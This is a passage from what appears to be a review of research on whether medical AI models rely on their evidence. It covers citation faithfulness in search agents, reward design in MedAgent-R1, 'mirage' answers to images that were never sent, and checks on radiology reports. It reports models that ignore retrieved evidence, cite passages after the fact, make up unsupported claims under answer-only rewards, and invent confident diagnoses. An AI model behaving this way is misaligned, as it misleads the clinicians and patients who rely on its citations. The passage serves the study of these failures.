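The researchers summarise their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. The rate was 14.0% and 14.8% on two of the three Wikipedia sets, but 9.1% on the other. Across all three, 145 of 1,123 claims had unfaithful citations, which is closer to one in eight. On a fourth set, with passages from the wider web, the rate was 2.9%.

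Even these figures have another possible explanation. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the edited passage contained the claim's words, so a model that cited it could have been following instructions clumsily. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it occurred.

They also tested whether training for correct answers improves citations. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the model's parameters shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were trained this way from the same Qwen model, mainly with rewards for correct final answers. Across the four question sets, their rates differed from Qwen's by between −1.6 and +4.3 points. The only clear difference was that R-Search did worse than Qwen on the web passages,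 at 5.9% against 2.9%. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave the agents fixed passages, whereas they had trained by running their own searches.

Both experiments used general questions, not medical ones. The rate varied about fivefold between question sets for the same model, so neither experiment gives a usable estimate for medicine.

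### A medical agent rewarded for correct answers

The most direct study of the problem in medicine is *MedAgent-R1*, in which Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a search agent on the same Qwen model. The agent answers multiple-choice exam questions and yes-no-maybe questions about research findings. It works out what it needs to know, then searches clinical guidelines and drug labels, a database of medical facts, or PubMed abstracts. Each search returns numbered passages, and the agent can search more than once. It then writes an evidence summary, in which every claim should cite a passage by number, and gives its answer.

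Training began with 38,000 worked examples that two larger models had produced together. The researchers kept only examples with correct answers and mostly well-supported claims. This first stage is supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model made eight attempts at each practice question, and the program compared each attempt's reward with those of the other seven:

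advantage = (reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight.

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

In the simplest version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If all eight attempts are correct, they earn the same reward, so a carefully cited attempt has no advantage over one with made-up support. If some are wrong, the reward favors whatever made the others right. When the model's stored knowledge is more reliable than its search results, the reward will often favor ignoring those results.

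Rewarding only correct answers raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but it also raised the share of claims without a supporting citation from 16.5% to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues call this share the fabrication rate, although it also includes true statements that lack a citation.

One of their examples shows both kinds of problem. The question is about the best first drug treatment for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years ago. The agent ran one search, found a guideline, and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. Only one of its three supporting claims had a citation. One of the uncited claims was that drugs like empagliflozin had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The agent had not retrieved the trial,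 so it had apparently confused two results from its training.

This rise in unsupported claims may not conflict with Khan and Bhuyan's finding that such rewards made little difference, because the two studies measured different things. Khan and Bhuyan required a citation on every sentence and discarded answers that broke this rule, so claims without citations, like those in the diabetes case, could not count as unsupported. In Chen and colleagues' tests, 2 to 28% of claims had no citation, depending on the model. Missing citations could therefore account for much of the 31.8%.

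### How the added rewards work

The full method replaces the simple reward with a sum:

total = (correct answer × gate) + 0.5 × support + 0.2 × relevance + 0.1 × brevity.

- Support: a small model trained to recognise when one text implies another compares each claim with the passages it cites and keeps the best score, from 0 to 1. A claim without a citation scores 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support reward is their average. If even one falls short, it is −0.5.
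- Gate: this is 1 if the support reward is positive and 0 otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns nothing for being correct unless every claim passes.
- Relevance: this is the share of searches that returned text close enough in meaning to the query. It discourages unfocused searching.
- Brevity: this is minus the number of searches divided by eight, and never below −1. Without it, the agent could gather many passages and cite several for each claim in the hope that one would fit.

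The next table applies the formula to the diabetes case. The first column is the attempt described above. The second is the full method's attempt, which ran three searches, retrieved the trial and cited a passage for all three claims. The third is an invented attempt with equally good citations and the wrong drug. The calculation assumes that every search was relevant and that the supported claims averaged 0.9.

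| Part of the reward | Correct answer, two claims uncited | Correct answer, all claims supported | Wrong answer, all claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer × gate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Support | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brevity | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Total | −0.06 | 1.61 | 0.61 |

The formula ranks a wrong answer with supported claims above a correct one with two uncited claims. This harsh ranking did not lower accuracy, which was 75.1% with the full method. The share of claims without a supporting citation fell to 4.7%, compared with 12.8% when the researchers removed only the gate. A bonus for support therefore reduces unsupported claims much less if a correct answer still earns full credit without support.

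Some of this success follows from the design, because the reward and the fabrication rate check nearly the same thing with different models. Two physicians confirmed that the improvement was real, agreeing with the model judge, GPT-5.5, 91% of the time on 300 cited claims. GPT-4o, an older but much larger model, had a fabrication rate of 8.8% in the same search loop without this training, so large current models may have less to gain. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the training on a model twice the size, but they did not try it on anything larger.

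None of the four parts rewards the agent for depending on the evidence it cites. An agent could post-rationalize by writing a claim from stored knowledge, then finding and citing a passage that agrees, and still receive the full reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce only that the evidence supports the claim, not that it influenced the decision.

### Taking the evidence away

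To test whether the agent depended on its search results, the researchers changed what the searches returned. The agent received passages retrieved for other questions in one condition, and only a notice that the search had found nothing relevant in the other.

| Training | Normal accuracy | Irrelevant passages | No passages | Loss with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% | 8.39 points |
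| Reward for correct answers only | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% | 5.18 points |
| Full method | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% | 16.62 points |

The researchers conclude that the model rewarded only for correct answers largely ignores its evidence, while the model trained with the full method uses it. The results without passages add some support, since rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by about 10 points when the model had no passages and by only 5 when it had good ones. That model seems to have learned mostly how to answer without evidence.

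The exact losses are doubtful, though. Chen and colleagues describe the test as covering 800 questions, but the normal scores match the averages for the four complete question sets, which hold about 7,000 questions, to the second decimal. The losses therefore seem to compare scores on different questions. The two columns with altered evidence don't have this problem. The full method scores 11 to 13 points below the model rewarded only for correct answers in those columns, although the two are almost equal under normal conditions. The choice of questions can't easily explain a gap that large.

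A bigger difficulty is that a model may lose little either because it never uses its evidence or because it uses good evidence and recognises irrelevant passages, as a doctor would want. Testing with random passages can't distinguish these explanations, because both kinds of model would answer from stored knowledge, but testing with reversed evidence could. The high rate of unsupported claims makes the first explanation more likely here but doesn't prove it.

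A large loss shows that the passages affected the answer, but not that the model used the right part of them or drew the right conclusion. A model trained to tie every claim to a passage may also score lower because it tries to build an answer out of irrelevant text. That can't explain the fall to 54.63% without any passages. This score is below even that of the supervised model from which the training started, so the full method seems to have made the model somewhat worse at answering unaided.

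The full method beats the model rewarded only for correct answers by about half a point when the search works, but trails it by almost 11 points when the search returns irrelevant text. If the search failed in this way on an additional 5% of questions, the second model, which relies less on evidence, would be right more often. Kim and colleagues' search found nothing relevant for 31% of their questions, so an additional 5% seems plausible in a hospital with a poorer collection.

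Accuracy may be the wrong measure for such failures. The agent's instructions require it to say when evidence is insufficient, and that warning would help a doctor more than a lucky guess. But the exam questions require an answer, and the test scores only whether it is correct. Counting how often each model gave a warning would show whether the full method lost accuracy on questions where it had flagged insufficient evidence or had simply answered wrongly.

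A small additional test came close to answering the main question. Physicians wrote 100 new questions about 2025 guideline updates, which the underlying Qwen model, from 2024, could not have learned in its original training. The full method answered 73% correctly. Chen and colleagues give no score for the model rewarded only for correct answers, which should have done clearly worse if it ignored its search results.

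### If the evidence is misleading

The removal test used irrelevant and missing evidence but no misleading evidence, which would be simple to test. In the diabetes case, the guideline recommends adding either of two classes of drug after a heart attack, and empagliflozin belongs to one of them. The researchers could edit the passage so that it recommends only the other class. A model that relied on the guideline would switch to that class, while one that answered from stored knowledge would still choose empagliflozin. They could then insert a dangerous recommendation and see whether the model flagged it.

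The second result is a reasonable concern because models accepted the absurd trials that Mo and colleagues gave them even without being trained for dependence. On general questions, *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of one set correctly from stored knowledge, but only 42.0% when it also received a misleading passage, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the correct answer and treat the passage with skepticism. Rewarding a model for staying close to its passages could make this worse, because the MedAgent-R1 formula doesn't check whether a passage is true. A claim that faithfully repeats a false passage gets full marks for support. It loses only the reward for a correct answer, and only if the falsehood changes that answer.

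*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) includes a medical test of this kind. The researchers inserted 15 wrong statements into the evidence for a system that answers questions about rare diseases. Some reversed an age threshold, and others named the wrong first-line treatment. They measured whether the model resisted each statement, whether it followed it, and whether someone could detect the error by tracing the citation. When an answer depends on its cited evidence and repeats a false statement from it, a reader can follow the citation to the faulty source, which isn't possible when the error comes from the model's stored knowledge and the citation is unrelated.

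### Other ways to train for evidence use

Patient records test evidence use better than exam questions, since a model can't have memorised them. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to diagnose heart conditions from intensive-care records and explain their reasoning. A separate model scored the explanation against each section of the record, taking the probability that the section supported the explanation minus the probability that it contradicted it. The total reward combined this score, given double weight, with rewards for a correct diagnosis and a readable format. A correct diagnosis earned credit even if the explanation was poor.

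For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by the record rose from 31.8% to 61.6%, and accuracy also improved. However, the scoring counts only the section with the strongest verdict. If the physical examination strongly supports an explanation and a scan contradicts it slightly less strongly, the explanation gets a high score that doesn't reflect the conflict.

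The study also counted lucky guesses, meaning correct diagnoses whose explanations the record contradicted. They made up 26% of gpt-oss-20b's diagnoses before any such training. A correct diagnosis can also be a guess when the record supports its explanation.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, reward each step of a model's reasoning. They worked with clinicians on a 15-item checklist that covers whether the model asks a clear question, finds evidence, judges its relevance, applies it to the patient and reviews the decision. A model judge marks each step only on the items that apply to it, so an early search isn't marked on how well later steps use the evidence. Each step's reward also depends on whether the final answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% accuracy on seven sets of medical questions when trained with rewards for correct answers alone, and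 61.2% when trained with the checklist as well. Its score for applying evidence rose from 23.3 to 41.4 out of 100, so it still didn't meet most of that part of the checklist.

In one case, a 12-year-old has four numb patches of skin from leprosy. The trained model found a passage that defines the more extensive form of the disease as six or more patches, and correctly chose the two-drug treatment for the milder form. An untrained model chose the three-drug adult treatment. The trained model's reasoning looks like real use of evidence, but the checklist measures only how the reasoning reads. The researchers accept that a model might learn to satisfy the checklist and still make unsupported claims. Changing "six or more" to "four or more" in the passage would show whether the model's choice of treatment depended on the passage.

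A reward could include such changes directly. Khan and Bhuyan propose copying words from a model's answer into an uncited passage during training and penalising the model if its citation moves. This takes little compute and needs no model judge, but it would teach the model only to resist copied words, and the model could still write its answers from stored knowledge.

*ProvenAI* (2026), which also concerns general questions, describes a broader measure. It scores the correctness of the answer and the choice of citations separately, then removes each source in turn to see whether the answer or the citations change. In medicine, such a test would need to group the papers that report the same finding and remove them together.

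Other researchers train models on edited evidence. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides general questions with passages in which names have been swapped, so that a model learns to give the answer in the passage even when it learned a different one earlier. The paper also describes an earlier method, KAFT, that mixes edited passages with irrelevant ones. This mix addresses the weakness in MedAgent-R1's removal test, because the model practises both following relevant text and ignoring irrelevant text. For medical use, the training would also need believable false claims and dangerous claims, with a reward for flagging them. Otherwise a model could learn to follow any passage on the right subject.

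## Medical image questions answered without the image

Evidence is easiest to remove when it is an image, because the question can stay the same. For example, a tester can ask what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows without sending the X-ray. A model that depends on the image should reply that it hasn't received one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tried this on vision-language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the models usually answered as if the image were there. The researchers call an answer a mirage when it describes an image nobody sent and shows no sign of doubt. Newer versions have since replaced all the models in the study.

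### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

The test set, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from retina photographs to licence plates. The models received each question with no image and no hint that one was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. Every model averaged more than 60%. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models reached 90 to 100%. The judge didn't check whether a reply described an image, so a bare answer such as the name of a plant also counted as a mirage.

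Many of the replies were detailed. Asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured report and reported no abnormalities. Gemini 3 Pro described a bright area in the left half of a brain scan and diagnosed a stroke. Asked the same question about a tissue slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The companies' own chat apps detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces did. This advantage seemed to disappear when the researchers added the words "Number of attachments: 1". Hospital software could easily create the same situation if it recorded an attachment and the upload then failed.

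To find out what models invent, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of nonexistent image, 200 times each: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a photo of a mole. "Normal" was among the most frequent diagnoses, but overall the model diagnosed disease far more often, including melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. This was partly due to the prompt, which stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, and the result comes from one model. Even so, a person whose photo of a mole failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

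### The mirage score

A model without images can also get the answers right. The mirage score measures how much of its accuracy it keeps:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of them correctly with the images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them. The model's mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, is 43.8 / 61.5, or 71%. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, the four models tested kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Scores for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

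These percentages overstate the problem because the score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. Random guessing on yes/no questions is right half the time. If a model guessed at random without images and scored 70% with them, its mirage score would be 71% (50/70), even if the wording gave no clues. The 430 questions used from VQA-RAD, one of the three medical benchmarks, are all yes/no questions about radiology images. Luck matters less on MicroVQA, which offers up to five options. Subtracting 20 points, the chance rate for five options, from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without images lowers its score from 71% to 57%, which still leaves a lot for the wording to explain.

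Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Random guessing can produce this result on yes/no questions, because it scores about 50% and images can then add at most about 50 points. The study's counts also contain exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions correctly without images, or 32.1%, and the images added 36.7 points.

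The comparison also works for systems that write whole reports, where a fixed template written without the scan can provide the baseline.

### A chest X-ray test that a text-only model can pass

The clearest evidence about wording comes from a text-only Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Researchers trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it hadn't seen, it outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the average of the human radiologists by more than 10%.

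The human baseline in *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was fairly weak. It came from three radiology residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. They scored 66%, 70% and 77% on 200 cases. Unlike the model, the residents hadn't trained on 100,000 questions in the same style.

The model probably learned that style. GPT-4o wrote ReXVQA's questions from written radiology reports and had to invent three wrong options for each, which may follow patterns that another model can learn. More than a third of the questions concern absent findings, and guessing a rare finding is usually correct on those. Asadi and colleagues don't identify which clues their model used.

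In surgery, a single word in the question can give away the answer. Surgeons mainly use the instrument called a "bipolar" to seal blood vessels, so a question about what the "bipolar" is doing can be guessed without the image. In *SurgCheck*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaced such names with neutral pointers, such as a red box around the instrument, and kept the image and the correct answer the same. The accuracy of five models trained on the original questions fell by 3.7 to 8.0 points. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar phrasing, because models without this training changed less, and one improved slightly.

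### Why accuracy falls when a model is told to guess

To find questions that a model can answer without the image, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the prompt told it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, its accuracy when told to guess was lower in 23, higher in five and the same in two.

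The researchers suggest that the two prompts lead models to answer differently. In their account, a model told that the image is missing will reason cautiously from the text of the question. Without that warning, it proceeds as if there were an image, describes a likely one, and draws on associations from its training, including patterns in the benchmark's questions. This explanation fits well with the finding that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. But the researchers didn't examine the model's internal workings, and the instruction to guess also asked for written reasons, which could itself have affected accuracy. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that passed the guessing check can still contain many questions that models can answer without the image.

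### Filtering the questions with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models:

1. Every model in the group answers the whole benchmark without images and without a warning that they are missing.
2. The tester deletes each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. As an option, the tester trains a text-only model on the deleted questions and any training set, then also deletes the questions that this model can answer.
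4. The models answer the remaining questions with the images.

The researchers skipped the optional step and applied the filter to three benchmarks. It deleted 74 to 77% of the questions. The table shows the results for MicroVQA.

| Model | All 1,042 questions, with images | All 1,042 questions, no images | Remaining 240 questions, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
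| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |

The filter itself lowers the scores in the last column, so comparing them with the 20% expected from random guessing among five options understates how much the models get from the images. If three models guessed independently, the filter would delete 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, even if every question required the image. It also tends to remove easy questions and keep those whose official answer is wrong. All three models chose a wrong option on every remaining question when they didn't have the image. If the wording still leads them to that option when they do have it, they can score below chance.

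The researchers accept that the remaining scores should only be used to compare the models in the group, not as absolute measures of visual skill. Even those comparisons are fragile, because the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks but the new order depends on about five questions in one and ten in the other.

A filtered benchmark may still contain questions that later models can answer blind. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, found that removing the questions one model could answer blind still left some that a better model could.

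### Does a model ignore an image it has?

High scores without images and the success of the text-only model show that the wording of questions can give answers away, but they don't establish that a vision-language model ignores an image when it has one. The invented descriptions reveal a different problem, which is that models can fail to detect that an image is missing.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, tested whether models use the images they are given. They asked seven mostly small models yes/no questions from three benchmarks, with and without the image. Average accuracy was 76.2% with the image and 54.4% without it, but 60.4% of the answers were the same in both cases.

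That sounds like a lot of answers that ignored the image, but two unrelated sets of yes/no answers also agree often. The models answered "yes" 48.7% of the time with the image and 49.6% without it. If the two sets had nothing to do with each other, they would agree in

0.487 × 0.496 + 0.513 × 0.504 = 0.50

of cases. So the observed agreement is only about 10 points above chance. This is an approximation, because the share of "yes" answers differs between the 21 combinations.

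The published averages also show how the answers changed. On a yes/no question, the answers with and without the image can agree only if both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate and the two accuracies are therefore enough to calculate the share of questions answered correctly both times, only with the image, only without it, and neither time.

| | Right without the image | Wrong without the image |
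|---|---|---|
| Right with the image | 45.5% | 30.7% |
| Wrong with the image | 8.9% | 14.9% |

Removing the image changed 39.6% of the answers, and in more than three quarters of these cases the answer given with the image was the correct one. The models clearly used the images, and doing so mostly helped. The 45.5% of answers that were correct both with and without the image could have come from the image, the wording of the question or luck.

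An unchanged answer is also a poor sign that the model is wrong. By these figures, about 63% of the wrong answers stayed the same without the image, compared with 60% of the right ones. Wu and colleagues likewise found that using unchanged answers to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.538, barely better than guessing. Measuring how far the model's preference shifted towards the opposite answer worked much better, at 0.711. Their full method, which combines several such measures, reached 0.736. The best method that asked a model the same question repeatedly and checked whether its answers agreed scored 0.586.

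Removing an image takes away everything in it, including the organ and the type of scan. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, removed only the abnormality. They used software to fill in each tumor, polyp or other lesion to match its surroundings, then asked vision-language models questions such as whether the image shows a polyp. As a control, they filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. A model that reacts only to signs of editing would respond to both images in the same way.

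Nine commercial models answered correctly on 83 to 89% of the original lesion images, but still reported the lesion in 41 to 62% of the images from which it had been erased. This is much stronger evidence that models sometimes disregard what an image shows. The area around the lesion seems to influence their answers, since the same models reported a lesion in only 9 to 31% of unedited images without one. They never reported one on a plain grey image, so they weren't answering from the question alone.

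Software that erases a lesion from an image can leave traces of it, in which case a model could reasonably answer "yes" when asked whether the lesion is present. Specialists reviewed 36 of the erasures and accepted 20. On those 20, the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 56%.

Scans can also be blurred or noisy. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took questions that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently, then degraded the images step by step to find the point where its share of confident correct answers fell to the score from always giving the most common answer. At that point, MedGemma still answered rather than abstaining in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the image collection and the type of damage.

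### Mirages as filling in a missing image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way these models learn. In training, a model sees an image and a question, and its error falls as it gives the correct answer a higher probability. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher error than the best one that uses them, by

*H*(answer | question) − *H*(answer | question, image),

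where *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains once the listed items are known. Suppose the wording alone makes "yes" correct 90% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally likely. Even a perfect reading of the image can reduce the error by at most 0.47 bits, so training gives the model less reason to look.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 58.8% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to image questions. But the share of answers that changed when the researchers swapped in a random image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. The test had only 400 questions, so the small gain in accuracy could be chance.

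Standard training also includes no examples with missing or mismatched images, so it does not determine how the model should respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany such a question. This would explain the bias towards serious disease, because people mostly collect and publish medical images that show something notable. It follows from their mathematics that training leaves the response undetermined, but the idea that the model substitutes a typical image is an assumption.

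Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suspect that a model producing a mirage sometimes forms false visual content internally and sometimes answers straight from the question's wording. They detected mirage-like answers from models' internal states, most clearly on VQA-RAD, where the questions contain few clues. They haven't yet shown that the two mechanisms cause different mirages.

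### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a remedy, TIDE, that supplies the missing training examples. TIDE first adjusts the part of the model that passes image information to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than others. It then trains the model on each question with four inputs: the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model learns to answer only when it has the correct image and to decline otherwise.

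The researchers trained 15 versions from 10 base models. The test covered 10 domains, including radiology, documents and video. On blank and wrong images, mirages fell from 45–88% of responses to 3–18%. The table gives averages over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Input | Response counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, another field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
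| Wrong image, same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Failure to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method works least well when a model receives another patient's scan of the same type, which is the most dangerous mistake in a hospital. The main drawback, shown in the last row, is that the model failed to answer 3.5 to 25% of valid questions across the four runs. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, reduced mirages to 2.9% but failed to answer 44% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The absolute mirage rates are probably too high, because the model judge counted more mirages than human reviewers did.

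Further tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B support the idea that the problem comes from examples missing in training. Extra training on correct images alone raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Teaching the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images left it at 77%. Random wrong images worked about as well as carefully chosen ones, so such examples are easy to make.

### Training a model to need the relevant region

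A model that declines to answer when an image is missing may still look at the wrong part of a valid one. In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a small model more directly to use the right part, with a large model as its teacher. Usually the small model learns to copy the teacher's answers to ordinary images. In their method, ECDD, it also learns how much its confidence should drop when the relevant region is masked.

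They measure confidence with the kind of margin that Liao and colleagues used for patient records, here the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one. If masking lowers the teacher's margin by *D*ₜ and the small model's by *D*ₛ, the penalty is

max(0, ρ*D*ₜ − *D*ₛ)²,

where ρ sets how much of the teacher's drop the small model must match. With ρ = 0.5, a teacher's drop of 4 sets a target of 2. A small model whose margin drops by only 1 gets a penalty of 1, while one whose margin drops by 3 gets none.

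The best results came from retina photographs, where the model had to find fatty deposits in a marked region. The new model's accuracy on the original images was 80.4%, almost the same as with ordinary copying (80.5%). Masking the region lowered its accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary model. Masking a random area of the same size had almost no effect on either model, so the new model wasn't just reacting to a black patch. It also responded more strongly than the ordinary model when software filled in the region, a change it hadn't seen in training, but the difference was smaller.

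The benefit was less clear elsewhere. In surgical images, hiding the instruments lowered accuracy from 73% to 34%, but hiding a random area of the same size also lowered it to 50%, and ordinary copying gave similar figures. On yes/no questions about pathology images, the new method scored 89.4% with the image and 69.1% without it, whereas ordinary training on the correct answers scored 88.6% and 82.3%. The new method's larger drop is partly a result of its training, which penalized confidence on blank images. It also scored higher, 66.4% compared with 61.9%, on unedited images where the wording points to the wrong answer. This is better evidence of a benefit, but the comparison still favors the new method because it had an extra round of training.

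The method needs a capable teacher and, for local findings, images on which someone has marked the relevant region. Lan and colleagues don't claim that it makes a model's answers depend on the correct evidence in clinical use.

Gurram and colleagues tested how well such training carries over to unedited images. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased lesions and matching control edits. In the main test, it reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and answered correctly on 84.9% of the images with real lesions. On images from new sources, it reported 8.3% of the erased lesions, compared with 31.5% to 42.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But it answered correctly on only 47.6% of the new-source images with real lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini.

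The researchers then used 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from one patient, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. MedScope-4B did no better at telling them apart than the model it had started from. Training on edited images can thus teach a model to handle erasures without making it better at recognising when an unedited image shows no polyp. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on similar pairs from a hospital outside its training data, but it reported 22.0% of the erased lesions as present in the images from new sources, up from 8.3%.

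## Checking radiology reports for errors

A radiology report lists what a scan shows and ends with a short conclusion. The doctors treating the patient often act on the report without looking at the scan. Radiologists make diagnostic errors in about 3 to 5% of interpretations, according to *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), and vision-language models that draft reports make errors too. Researchers have therefore built verifiers that check a report before anyone relies on it. A verifier that is given the scan may not use it. In Gurram and colleagues' tests, the models kept reporting lesions that had been erased from the scans.

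### What can go wrong in a report

Most of the errors that matter to a patient fall into five groups:

- False finding: the report describes pneumonia that the scan doesn't show.
- Missed finding: the scan shows a tumor that the report never mentions.
- Wrong side: a fracture of the left hip becomes a fracture of the right.
- Wrong severity: a large collection of fluid becomes a small one.
- Wrong negation: "a collapsed lung" becomes "no collapsed lung", or the reverse.

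A checker can compare the report with one that a radiologist wrote about the same scan, look for contradictions within the report, or compare it with the scan. The first method can reveal every error on the list if the radiologist was right, but it mainly helps developers who test a system on old scans. A new patient's scan has no radiologist's report yet, and once a radiologist has written one, there is little need for a draft.

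In daily practice, a report can be checked only against its own text or the scan. Checking the text takes little effort, but it can't reveal that the report has left out a tumor altogether, or that a kidney stone it consistently places on the left is really on the right.

### Comparing a draft with a radiologist's report

Older metrics count the words two reports share, so changing "left" to "right" barely affects the score. GREEN, an earlier metric based on a language model, compares the two reports, counts clinically significant errors in six categories and describes each in free text. It doesn't link these descriptions to particular sentences, so the count is hard to check.

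Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, divide the comparison into three steps:

1. Extraction. A language model splits each report into single findings. For each one it records whether the finding is normal or abnormal, the side, any measurements, any change since an earlier scan, and how urgent it is: critical, urgent, notable or routine.
2. Matching. The model pairs findings about the same structure and the same abnormality, even when they disagree. "Moderate edema" and "no edema" form a pair, so the contradiction counts once, not as an omission plus an invention.
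3. Grading. Fixed rules compare features such as side and status, and the model judges others, such as severity and location. A difference that would change the patient's treatment is major.

The main score is the number of significant errors, meaning errors on anything above routine. The table uses the paper's example of a scan ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lungs).

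| Radiologist's report | Generated report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missed, critical |
| Moderate fluid in the lungs | No fluid in the lungs | Wrong negation, urgent |
| Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right lung | Unsupported, urgent |
| Moderate fluid around both lungs | Small amount on the right, moderate on the left | Too small a difference to count |
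| Slightly enlarged heart | Slightly enlarged heart | Correct |
| Stable wear of the spine | Worsening wear of the spine | Routine, so not significant |

The generated report has three significant errors. The most serious is that it leaves out "no pulmonary embolism", which is a normal finding but was the answer to the doctor's question.

Corbière and colleagues measured agreement with radiologists using Kendall's tau, which compares how two judges rank pairs of reports. It is 1 if the judges always agree on which report has more errors and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. RadMatch reached 0.79 on one set of chest X-ray reports, close to the 0.81 between radiologists and well above GREEN's 0.63. Without ties, 0.79 means agreement on about 90% of pairs.

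CT reports were harder. Across 300 of them, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists on significant errors was 0.45, about the same as the radiologists' agreement with one another (0.40). This is a low standard because radiologists often disagree about which errors matter. They agreed much more on the total number of errors (0.69), but RadMatch's agreement with them was only 0.53.

Splitting the work into steps did not improve the rankings. The same model did about as well when the researchers only asked it for the number of significant errors, scoring 0.81 on the X-ray reports. The steps do produce a record that a person can inspect. Three radiologists reviewed RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted. However, they agreed with only 75 of the 100 errors it rated significant and downgraded the rest.

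RadMatch also did better when another group tested it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, ran it on 100 chest X-ray reports and got a tau of 0.58 for all errors, compared with 0.45 for GREEN. Counting the findings in both reports gave 0.29. Longer reports have more room for errors, so some of any metric's agreement with radiologists may reflect length.

### A report written without the scan

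Corbière and colleagues compared the error counts with those of a baseline that does not depend on the scan. For each dataset, they assembled one report that states only normal findings and scored it as if a model had written it for every patient. Many radiologists start from such a template and edit it.

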